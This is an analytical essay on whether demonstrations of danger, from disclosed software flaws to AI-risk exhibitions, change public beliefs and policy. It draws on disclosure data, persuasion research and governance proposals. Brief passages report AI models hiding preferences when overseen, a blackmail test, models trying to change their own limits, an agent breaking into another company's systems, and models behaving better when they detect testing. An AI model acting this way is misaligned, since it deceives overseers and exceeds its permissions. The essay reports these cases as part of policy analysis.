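Project Glasswing gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these companies more than doubled their disclosures of security flaws relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms without access, and repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited about 6.5 of the flaws disclosed each month within three months of disclosure, so the share exploited fell as the total grew. Mosk's estimates rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change.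 They also provide little evidence about the effects of publishing unrepaired flaws, since firms usually disclose their own flaws along with a repair.

Google Project Zero argues that publishing a flaw after a vendor misses the deadline to fix it barely helps attackers. It says a typical report covers one part of a longer attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another way in. This is plausible for phones and browsers, where an attacker usually has to combine several flaws. It would not have applied to Firesheep, which was a finished tool.

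A repair can reveal the flaw it fixes, because attackers can compare the old code with the new. In Schoen's data, repairs to Apple's WebKit browser engine shipped to users an average of 61 days after they appeared in its public code, compared with 25 days for Google's Chrome.

Some attackers move very fast once working attack code is public. The security company CrowdStrike saw one attack begin 35 minutes after the code appeared, according to Lagonsin (2026) in *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes*. CrowdStrike also reported that attackers exploited 91% of flaws within 48 hours, but that figure covers only flaws that it had observed attackers using, as Cerrudo (2026) explains in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*. Lagonsin applies the figure too broadly, to all flaws with public code.

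In Mosk's data, companies other than the largest technology firms and Chinese firms disclosed 84,790 flaws between January 2024 and March 2026. By late October 2026, 4.75% of these flaws had public attack code and 1.49% had known attacks. Known attacks had therefore used at most 31% of the flaws with public code, even if every attacked flaw had such code. Some attacks go undetected, but probably not enough to bring that figure near 91%.

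Other estimates of how quickly attackers exploit disclosed flaws vary widely because they start from different sets of flaws. Rapid7, another security company, found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) reports 63% for 332 exploited flaws. But Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, reports a median of 80 days for the 495 flaws with the first evidence of attacks in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. Those 495 include old flaws that attackers had only just begun to use.

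Classification errors can affect results as much as the choice of which flaws to study. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a database that had mistakenly recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. Correcting this error reduced the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" from 458 to 86.

Garrity's data do not show a steady rise in early attacks either. In 2024, 23.6% of newly exploited flaws were attacked on or before the day they were published. The share rose to about 29% in 2025 (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 2026*) and fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. In that half-year, attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within a month of publication, about as many as in earlier periods, although the number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months.

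When attackers find a flaw first, publication cannot have alerted them to it. In *M-Trends 2026*, the security firm Mandiant estimated that exploitation in 2025 began on average seven days before a patch was available (Kutscher, 2026). A few flaws that attackers used for months could skew this average.

Published attack code also helps defenders recognise attacks. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) presents a program that turns such code into detection rules. Of the flaws examined in the paper, 37 had a published rule, and for 33 of these, usable attack code had come out before the rule, by a median of 22 days.

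Faster repairs help only if people install them. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that the credit-rating company Moody's found organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be using. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*, which describes data from the telecommunications company Verizon, reports that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws on an official American list of exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. Publicity may get a company to release a repair in weeks but still leave most of its customers exposed.

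### Learning about a risk by experience

A demonstration can draw people's attention, change their beliefs or change their behavior. Researchers can directly observe how software companies behave, but experiments on individuals more often measure what people believe or say they would do.

In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues had 100 students choose between gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The others learned them by pressing buttons on a computer and seeing one outcome at a time, for as long as they liked. One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is much like deciding whether to pay for protection against a rare accident. Among students who read the description, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by experience.

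Students in the second group typically tried each option about seven times. The chance of never seeing a 10% loss in seven tries is:

*0.9⁷ ≈ 48%*

So nearly half would never have experienced the loss. Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the difference in a 2018 analysis of more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people, and found that these small samples were its largest cause.

Experience therefore makes people less careful about rare harms until one occurs. Someone who has driven for twenty years without being hacked weighs a written warning against that record. A demonstration adds one striking case to the record. It can also make the harm seem more common than it is, because researchers choose what to show and leave out the uneventful days. The experiments explain complacency better than they predict the effect of a video, because the students chose between known gambles for small stakes,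 and watching a stranger's Jeep stop on a highway is not quite personal experience.

### Vivid details and single victims

Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments on vivid information in 1982 and found that most did not show it to be more persuasive, despite what the availability heuristic would suggest. Pictures, film and concrete language usually changed people's judgements no more than plain text did. Individual case histories were more persuasive than statistics, but perhaps only because people make poor use of statistics.

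Participants in these experiments had to pay attention to the material. Taylor and Thompson suggested that vividness might matter more when messages compete for attention, as they do outside the laboratory. Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly tested this in 1993 by letting some people come across a message without being told to study it. Those people found the vivid version less memorable and less persuasive, apparently because the colourful details distracted from the argument. In 2011 Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found that vividness made a message more persuasive when only the central point was vivid.

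This fits some of the earlier cases. Firesheep's sidebar showed the actual danger, that anyone in the room could open a stranger's account. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the memorable detail was an executive's affair, which had little to do with why the result was worrying. This comparison was made after the outcomes were known, so it is only an illustration.

A single identified victim is one kind of vivid detail. In one experiment from a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 for an unrelated task and then invited them to give some of it to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14. People who received both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics seemed to reduce the effect of Rokia's story.

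Later research has found a much smaller effect. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between seeing an identified victim and helping, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was larger when the victim was a single child in poverty shown in a photograph. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then found signs that researchers had left unsuccessful experiments unpublished. They repeated the 2007 study with 1,004 people and found essentially no effect. The replication is not a perfect test, because its participants made hypothetical donations while the original participants gave real money.

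Elliston Berry's story may still have mattered to Congress, because a year of campaigning in person is a much stronger treatment than a paragraph about a child. But the experiments suggest that adding a name and a photograph to a warning usually achieves little on its own.

### Fear and something to do about it

In 1965, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. The more frightening leaflets made students more inclined to say they wanted a vaccination but hardly changed how many got one. Half the students also received a map with the health centre marked, though most must already have known where it was, and were asked to plan a time to go. About 28% of that group got the injection, compared with 3% of the rest.

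The experiment was small, but later research supports its main lesson. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples, with 27,372 people in total, and measured effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when messages told people they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when they did not. Frightening messages also worked better for actions that people had to take only once.

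Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which frightening messages backfired. A 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok was less favourable to such messages. It covered only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to respond, and then measured behaviour. In these experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. The two reviews differ on whether fear alone is useful, but both support giving people a feasible response.

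Most of this research concerns health, where frightened people can see a doctor or stop smoking. Owners of a hackable car could do little until the company offered a repair. Still, the pattern resembles Kingdon's point about ready solutions. It may also help explain why demonstrations tend to produce one-off repairs more easily than lasting enforcement.

### Deceived or only unsure

In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed each of 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of a video that had already gone viral, BuzzFeed's fake of Barack Obama with Jordan Peele's voice. Two were short cuts, 4 and 26 seconds long, in which Obama seemed to insult Donald Trump. The third was the full video, in which Peele appears and explains the trick. They then asked the participants whether Obama had ever said those words.

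Across the three groups, 16% believed that he had, 51% did not, and 33% were unsure. The two deceptive cuts did not mislead significantly more people than the full video, but they left more people unsure, at about 35% and 37%, compared with 27.5% for the full version. People who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

Many people who see a deepfake may therefore be left uncertain rather than deceived. The harm would then be closer to the "liar's dividend" that Chesney and Citron had described. But because everyone in the experiment saw a video, it cannot show how many people would have been unsure without one. The result for the full video is mildly encouraging for people who make demonstrations, because explaining the trick reduced uncertainty. Still, more than a quarter of those who saw the explanation did not know whether the quotation was real.

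### Stories about AI

In an experiment on concern about AI risks, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or an AI-designed chemical weapon. Each story had one version about an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. Every story increased this concern, but the versions with a victim increased it more. Participants rated those versions as more vivid, and in a statistical analysis, the difference in vividness explained the difference in concern.

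That analysis is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers assigned the stories but not the vividness ratings, and people who were already more worried might have found the same story more vivid. The most effective story was about a fictional victim of a nerve agent, while the others came from news reports, so fiction can increase concern. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the experiment measured how worried they were, not whether they acted.

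Worrying about distant dangers does not seem to make people worry less about present ones. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about AI threatening humanity made people more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

It is harder to tell whether greater concern changes which policies people support. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary rules for AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a rule that put safety first than one that favoured innovation. The preference was stronger among those who considered AI risky. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not try to change how risky people thought AI was, so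 a message that raises concern might not change their choices. Highly educated, well-paid managers and professionals also preferred rules that put safety first, but less strongly. They probably resemble officials more closely than the average respondent does.

No published experiment appears to have compared officials who saw a live AI demonstration with similar officials who did not. Private briefings may well have changed minds, but without a comparison group nobody can say how many would have changed anyway. In a 2022 review of paired experiments, Joshua Kertzer found that political elites usually respond much as the public does, which gives some reason to apply the other results to officials.

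In a study published in 2021, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. This raised the chance that a municipality would adopt such letters by 10 percentage points. The mayors saw no victim or staged disaster, but the policy was cheap and they could introduce it themselves.

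## Rival strategies for communicating AI risk

Campaigners who worry about advanced AI have a harder message to deliver than the researchers who advised Brazilian mayors, because they want officials to make sacrifices now to prevent a disaster nobody has seen. The campaigners disagree about whether to show officials the danger, explain it to them in private, talk to the public about more familiar harms, or prepare for when something goes wrong.

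### An exhibition in Congress

On 24 February 2025, research groups from 14 universities demonstrated AI risks in the Rayburn House Office Building on Capitol Hill. The Center for AI Policy, the campaign group that organised the event, reported in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025) that Representative Bill Foster and many congressional staff tried tools that designed new viruses, faked voices and misrepresented drone deployments.

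In MAIA's *Congressional Exhibition on Advanced AI, Feb 2025*, students from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describe two demonstrations they brought to the exhibition. The first was a system that collected public information about a business from sites such as Yelp, phoned the business and kept the conversation going in a synthetic voice. Thousands of such calls could block an emergency line or flood a congressional office with fake constituents. The second, based on earlier research, presented evidence that a model hid its preferences when it detected human oversight.

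The best argument for such events is that busy people can judge some dangers for themselves. Anyone can hear whether a phone call is convincing, but visitors need an expert to explain what a model's hidden preferences mean. The students also proposed measures including digital watermarks for synthetic voices and outside safety audits for advanced models. Watermarks are a weak remedy because criminals can choose software that doesn't add them.

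The center's director, Jason Green-Lowe, was confident that the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass a law. No law is known to have resulted, and the center has since closed. But Congress passed few AI laws in that period, so the lack of a resulting law is only weak evidence against live demonstrations.

### What an optimist can say to any demonstration

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *A shortcoming of concrete demonstrations as AGI risk advocacy* that demonstrations can fail to persuade AI optimists who understand the programs being tested. When a program does something alarming in a test, such an optimist can inspect the code and training data and reply that of course it did that. The test hurt nobody and did not surprise the optimist, who therefore sees no reason to worry more. Some campaigners go further than Byrnes's original argument and believe that demonstrations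 cannot persuade any AI optimists.

Byrnes thinks an optimist may be right about how an algorithm will behave but wrong about the danger, perhaps because they trust people or institutions too much. A demonstration of the algorithm's behavior cannot correct that mistake. It may still teach something to viewers who expected the algorithm to behave better, and Byrnes thinks it is worth trying for them.

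One reader replied that the failed demonstrations may just have been weak. Someone who has never seen a gun might laugh at the idea that a small piece of metal could hurt them from a distance, until it shoots an apple out of their hand. Byrnes agreed that a stronger demonstration would work on some people, but said it would not persuade someone who believes that no government would let a dangerous system run, because only a real disaster could prove that person wrong. The reader then suggested asking what share of key officials a demonstration would influence, and at what cost, but nobody in the discussion had those numbers.

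### Seventy meetings with lawmakers

The 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* argues for persuading officials first. It says that good safety practices already exist, but governments do not enforce them because most of the people who shape AI policy do not believe there is a problem. A private meeting lets a campaigner find out what an official believes about AI risk.

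ControlAI, a campaign group, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Its policy adviser Leticia Garcia recounts the meetings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 80 to 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study the subject. Many lawmakers were glad to have 45 minutes to ask "silly questions".

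Garcia advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner lacks the authority to make that case alone. She prefers to start with a 2023 statement in which Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies called for the world to prioritize reducing that risk.

One in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the extinction risk and calls for rules on the most advanced systems. Garcia gives this more weight than kind words after a meeting, because politicians are usually polite to visitors. The rate is impressive for such a strong statement, but lawmakers who accepted the invitation were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored it, and signing commits them to much less than voting would. ControlAI wants a regulator that would license the training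 of large models, but a year later Britain's AI Security Institute still depended on companies' goodwill.

Readers of Garcia's account raised two other difficulties. If a small group can win lawmakers over this easily, lobbyists with more to offer can presumably do the same. Legislators may also struggle to justify spending time on an issue voters are not asking about.

### Jobs and children before extinction

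In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) aim to mobilise voters on AI risk. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to do so, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. In separate surveys of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

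Online searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the open letters and summits of 2023, then rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage more with things that affect their own lives.

Their explanation is less well supported than their ranking of the messages. Part of it rests on terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs. Many Labs 4, a replication project across 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce a classic result of that theory. Frightening messages also did not backfire in the review by Tannenbaum and colleagues.

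*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is hard for the theory to explain because it moved the public by depicting a threat to everyone's survival. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that millions of viewers still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If so, warnings about extinction might become more persuasive once more people have had bad experiences with AI, and campaigners could use the two kinds of message in turn.

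The main risk is that worry about familiar harms will lead only to laws about those harms. Parents alarmed about chatbots may get age checks, which would do nothing about a model that breaks out of a test. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that attention to everyday harms will create demand for broader measures, but their message test could not show whether it does.

A campaign that frightens people without giving them anything to do can be dangerous. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the motive for a violent attack in 2026 to writings about AI doom. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn fear and anger into political action.

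### Policies waiting in a drawer

The economist Milton Friedman thought that only a crisis, actual or perceived, produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change* accepts most of this, though its author doubts that crises are the only route. On this view, campaigners should write policies before a crisis and keep them ready.

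Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, propose that states settle the purpose, main duties and wording of possible agreements now and leave the hardest questions about enforcement until later. Each agreement would come in separate parts, so that governments could pick the ones that fit the crisis that occurs. Climate policy has a precedent, an American draft on phasing down a group of refrigerant gases that existed for years before states adopted it in Rwanda in 2016 as the Kigali Amendment.

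British ministers similarly activated an offence that was already in legislation after the Grok images. But a finished draft can also sit unused. *On using crises to shift political will for AI*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a bill to make synthetic DNA companies screen orders for dangerous viruses. Nearly everyone supports this requirement, including the industry, yet the bill had waited in a congressional committee for more than seven months.

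A crisis also helps whoever has a draft ready, whether or not it is good. Chatham House points out that developing countries had little say in new banking rules that affected them after the 2007–2008 financial crisis.

### Would a serious incident bring agreement?

Many people who work on AI policy hope for a warning shot, an incident that reveals a much larger danger without being the catastrophe itself. They often cite Chernobyl. States have responded very differently to nuclear accidents and other shared dangers.

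| Event | International response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | No treaty | – |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol, a binding phase-out | About two years |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding conventions | Five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan | Six months |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | A binding pandemic agreement without the United States | Five years |

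Severity does not explain the pattern. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, and Covid-19 killed far more people than any of the other events. Chernobyl's fallout crossed borders, and investigators could trace it to one reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, had the Soviet Union as a member, and employed both nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty.

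States also agreed quickly because they asked little of one another. The Chernobyl conventions require governments to report accidents that could affect other countries, and they set up a system for providing help after an accident. States did not adopt a binding convention on reactor safety until 1994.

The Montreal Protocol required more, but scientists had warned about the ozone layer since 1974, and the UN's environment programme had spent years preparing for negotiations. DuPont, a major producer of the harmful chemicals, had developed profitable substitutes and now supported a ban. During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments disputed the virus's origin and competed for vaccines.

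After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear industry set up an institute that inspected its members' plants and compared their performance. Operators around the world copied the model after Chernobyl. An incident that doesn't lead to a treaty may still lead to an institution that helps after the next one.

Chatham House draws similar lessons from the financial crisis, Covid-19 and WannaCry, malicious software that in May 2017 locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. The attack cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little international governance followed because no institution had the authority or a plan. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting rules if its cause is clear, it harms all the major powers alike, and trusted experts and institutions are already in place.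 These conditions are a reasonable guide, but they come from a few cases whose outcomes were already known and have not been tested as forecasts.

AI meets few of these conditions so far. After a serious failure, investigators might have to work out whether to blame the model, the company that deployed it or an attacker. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out that no international body is responsible for coordinating responses to AI incidents. Chatham House proposes giving part of that job to the existing network of national AI safety institutes.

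The response to an incident also depends on who the victim is. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* argues that the Hugging Face breach moved few people because one AI company's agent hacking another "sounds like their problem". A breach at a hospital or airport would have brought lawsuits and louder demands for rules. The essay therefore advises campaigners to publicise incidents that a sceptical official would feel affected by. The events of October fit this advice, since the US government announced a reporting duty within days of learning that models had reached its own websites. But that was a national rule, and an incident that alarms one government may not bring it closer to agreeing with another.

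### Alarms that come too early

In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and many people ridiculed him. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, generalises from his case, arguing that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first. The technology is still too weak to justify the alarm, so others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves, the alarm is hard to raise again because people have learned to think of it as silly.

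Companies can make alarm fade faster by removing the sign that caused it. When chatbots claimed to be conscious, developers instructed them to treat the question as open, which ended the embarrassing conversations without revealing whether any model was conscious. Yudkowsky and Soares also list early signs of deception and of models trying to change their own limits. They accept that these models were weak and may only have been playing a role, but note that people once expected such behaviour to cause alarm.

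A warning dismissed as hype could plausibly make later warnings less effective, but the claim that this applies to all AI alarms is too strong. Many researchers dismissed the warning about GPT-2 as hype, yet officials responded at once to the warning about Mythos Preview, even though critics again suspected marketing. Early doubts about car hacking did not prevent the Jeep recall either. In both fields, the later evidence was stronger and concerned identifiable victims. These examples can't show how often the effect occurs, because there is no record of the warnings that people were afraid to repeat.

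### A scare in the middle of a race

Even an undeniable warning shot might not slow two rivals who each fear losing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and the leader wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, both countries suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. In the simplest version, the follower wins nothing:

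*payoff from leading = πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*payoff from following = −(1 − π)D*

The catastrophe would strike the follower as well, so it appears in both lines and cancels out when a country compares them, leaving π*V* − *I*. Each country therefore prefers to lead whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ π, however bad the catastrophe would be. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π.

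Suppose that *I* is 10, π is 0.8 and *D* is 50. Each country would rather lead once the prize is worth more than 12.5, but should expect to lose by deploying unless it is worth more than 25. A warning shot that convinces both countries that *D* is 100 raises the second threshold to 37.5 but leaves the first, where they start racing, at 12.5. This doubles the range of prizes for which they race despite an expected loss.

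The race can speed up if each country believes its own system is safer. Suppose each puts its own chance of success at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. Leading then has a second benefit, because it seems to lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. If the harm from a catastrophe, *D*, is 50, that benefit is worth 5, and the prize above which a country prefers to lead falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If *D* is 100, the threshold falls to zero, so with these beliefs, greater fear of catastrophe makes each country keener to lead.

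This result depends on what people learn from the warning shot. In Tan's account, they learn that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, but they might instead learn that it is more likely. If π falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for both countries in the simple version, the point at which they prefer to lead rises from 12.5 to 20, so the warning shot slows the race.

The model also assumes that if one country holds back, its rival will deploy. Tan notes that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled an earlier stage, when countries can still decide whether to race. In their model, a large enough shared danger can make mutual restraint stable. Tan accepts that a warning shot could help during a race if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making an unsafe developer pay or by guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

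### Agreeing on triggers beforehand

Governments could avoid some arguments about what an incident means by deciding in advance how to respond. Bank regulators already do this. After the financial crisis, they began to score the world's largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. Chatham House proposes emergency powers over AI that would also take effect under conditions defined beforehand. A government could then demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system. Courts and public reporting would guard against misuse.

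A penalty meant to prevent a global catastrophe has to apply before the catastrophe happens, because nobody would be left to collect it afterward. Tan suggests that a developer deposit a large sum before deploying an advanced system and lose the money for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong.

Smaller incidents could also serve as triggers. For example, if an agent entered an outside system without permission, its developer might have to report it within three days and suspend that kind of test until an independent evaluator confirmed the fix. Such a rule would have applied to the first break-in of 2026 without requiring proof that the model was misaligned.

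Agreeing beforehand also helps with the problem Byrnes identified, that people can easily call a result obvious after a demonstration, even if they would have struggled to predict it. One sceptic who replied to Byrnes named results that would change their mind, such as a single-minded, goal-seeking agent arising from a model trained only to predict text. If officials made similar lists, they would find it harder to explain away each new result.

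Since 2023, AI companies have published their own thresholds for when a model needs stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed its threshold for helping people make dangerous weapons. So a threshold can prompt action without a public scare or proof that a model has crossed it. But a company can rewrite its own policy when meeting a threshold becomes expensive. Under the White House order of June 2026, the government decides when a model has crossed a threshold, but the steps that follow are voluntary.

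Triggers also have weaknesses. A developer can prepare a model for a known test, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A low threshold will cause false alarms, and people may learn to ignore it, while a high one may be reached too late. Nobody can list every possible incident in advance, so governments would still need people with the authority to respond to unexpected ones.

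### When publicity is worth the extra harm

Someone who discovers a danger before any trigger exists still has to decide whether to show it to the public. Suppose that a weakness already does harm worth 100 a year. Publicity has a 40% chance of bringing the repair forward by two years. It also teaches more people to exploit the weakness, which raises the harm by 30% until the repair:

*expected benefit = 0.4 × 2 × 100 = 80*

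*cost if repair takes six months = 0.3 × 100 × 0.5 = 15*

*cost if repair takes three years = 0.3 × 100 × 3 = 90*

Publicity has a net benefit of 65 if the repair takes six months and a net harm of 10 if it takes three years. The benefits and harms are equal if the repair takes two years and eight months.

The figure of 15 assumes that the extra harm lasts six months even if publicity fails to speed up the repair. If the repair instead takes six months when publicity works and two and a half years when it doesn't, the average extra harm is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 75 = 51. The net benefit then falls from 65 to 29, so a researcher who counts only the quick repair will publish too readily.

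Withholding the working tool can change the answer. If people see the danger but cannot easily copy the attack, the harm might rise by only 10%, and even a three-year wait would result in 30 units of harm rather than 90. The public would find the claim harder to check, so someone independent should test the full version.

For a staged experiment such as the blackmail test, which gives criminals little to copy, the larger cost may be lost trust if people later decide that the presenters exaggerated. A short checklist covers both kinds of cost:

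- Can a named firm or agency act on the demonstration? If not, the 40% in the example is probably much too high.
- Is a remedy ready, or at least close? The wait for a repair determines how long the extra harm lasts.
- Has someone with no stake in the result checked it, or can viewers repeat it themselves?
- Do the presenters state its limits as prominently as the result, including how they arranged the test and what it cannot show about ordinary use?
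- Has everyone at risk agreed to take part? The MIT students called only businesses that had volunteered, whereas the drivers around the hacked Jeep had no choice.

In a private meeting, a demonstration that fails the first two points may still help an official decide who should have the power to act and what remedy to prepare.
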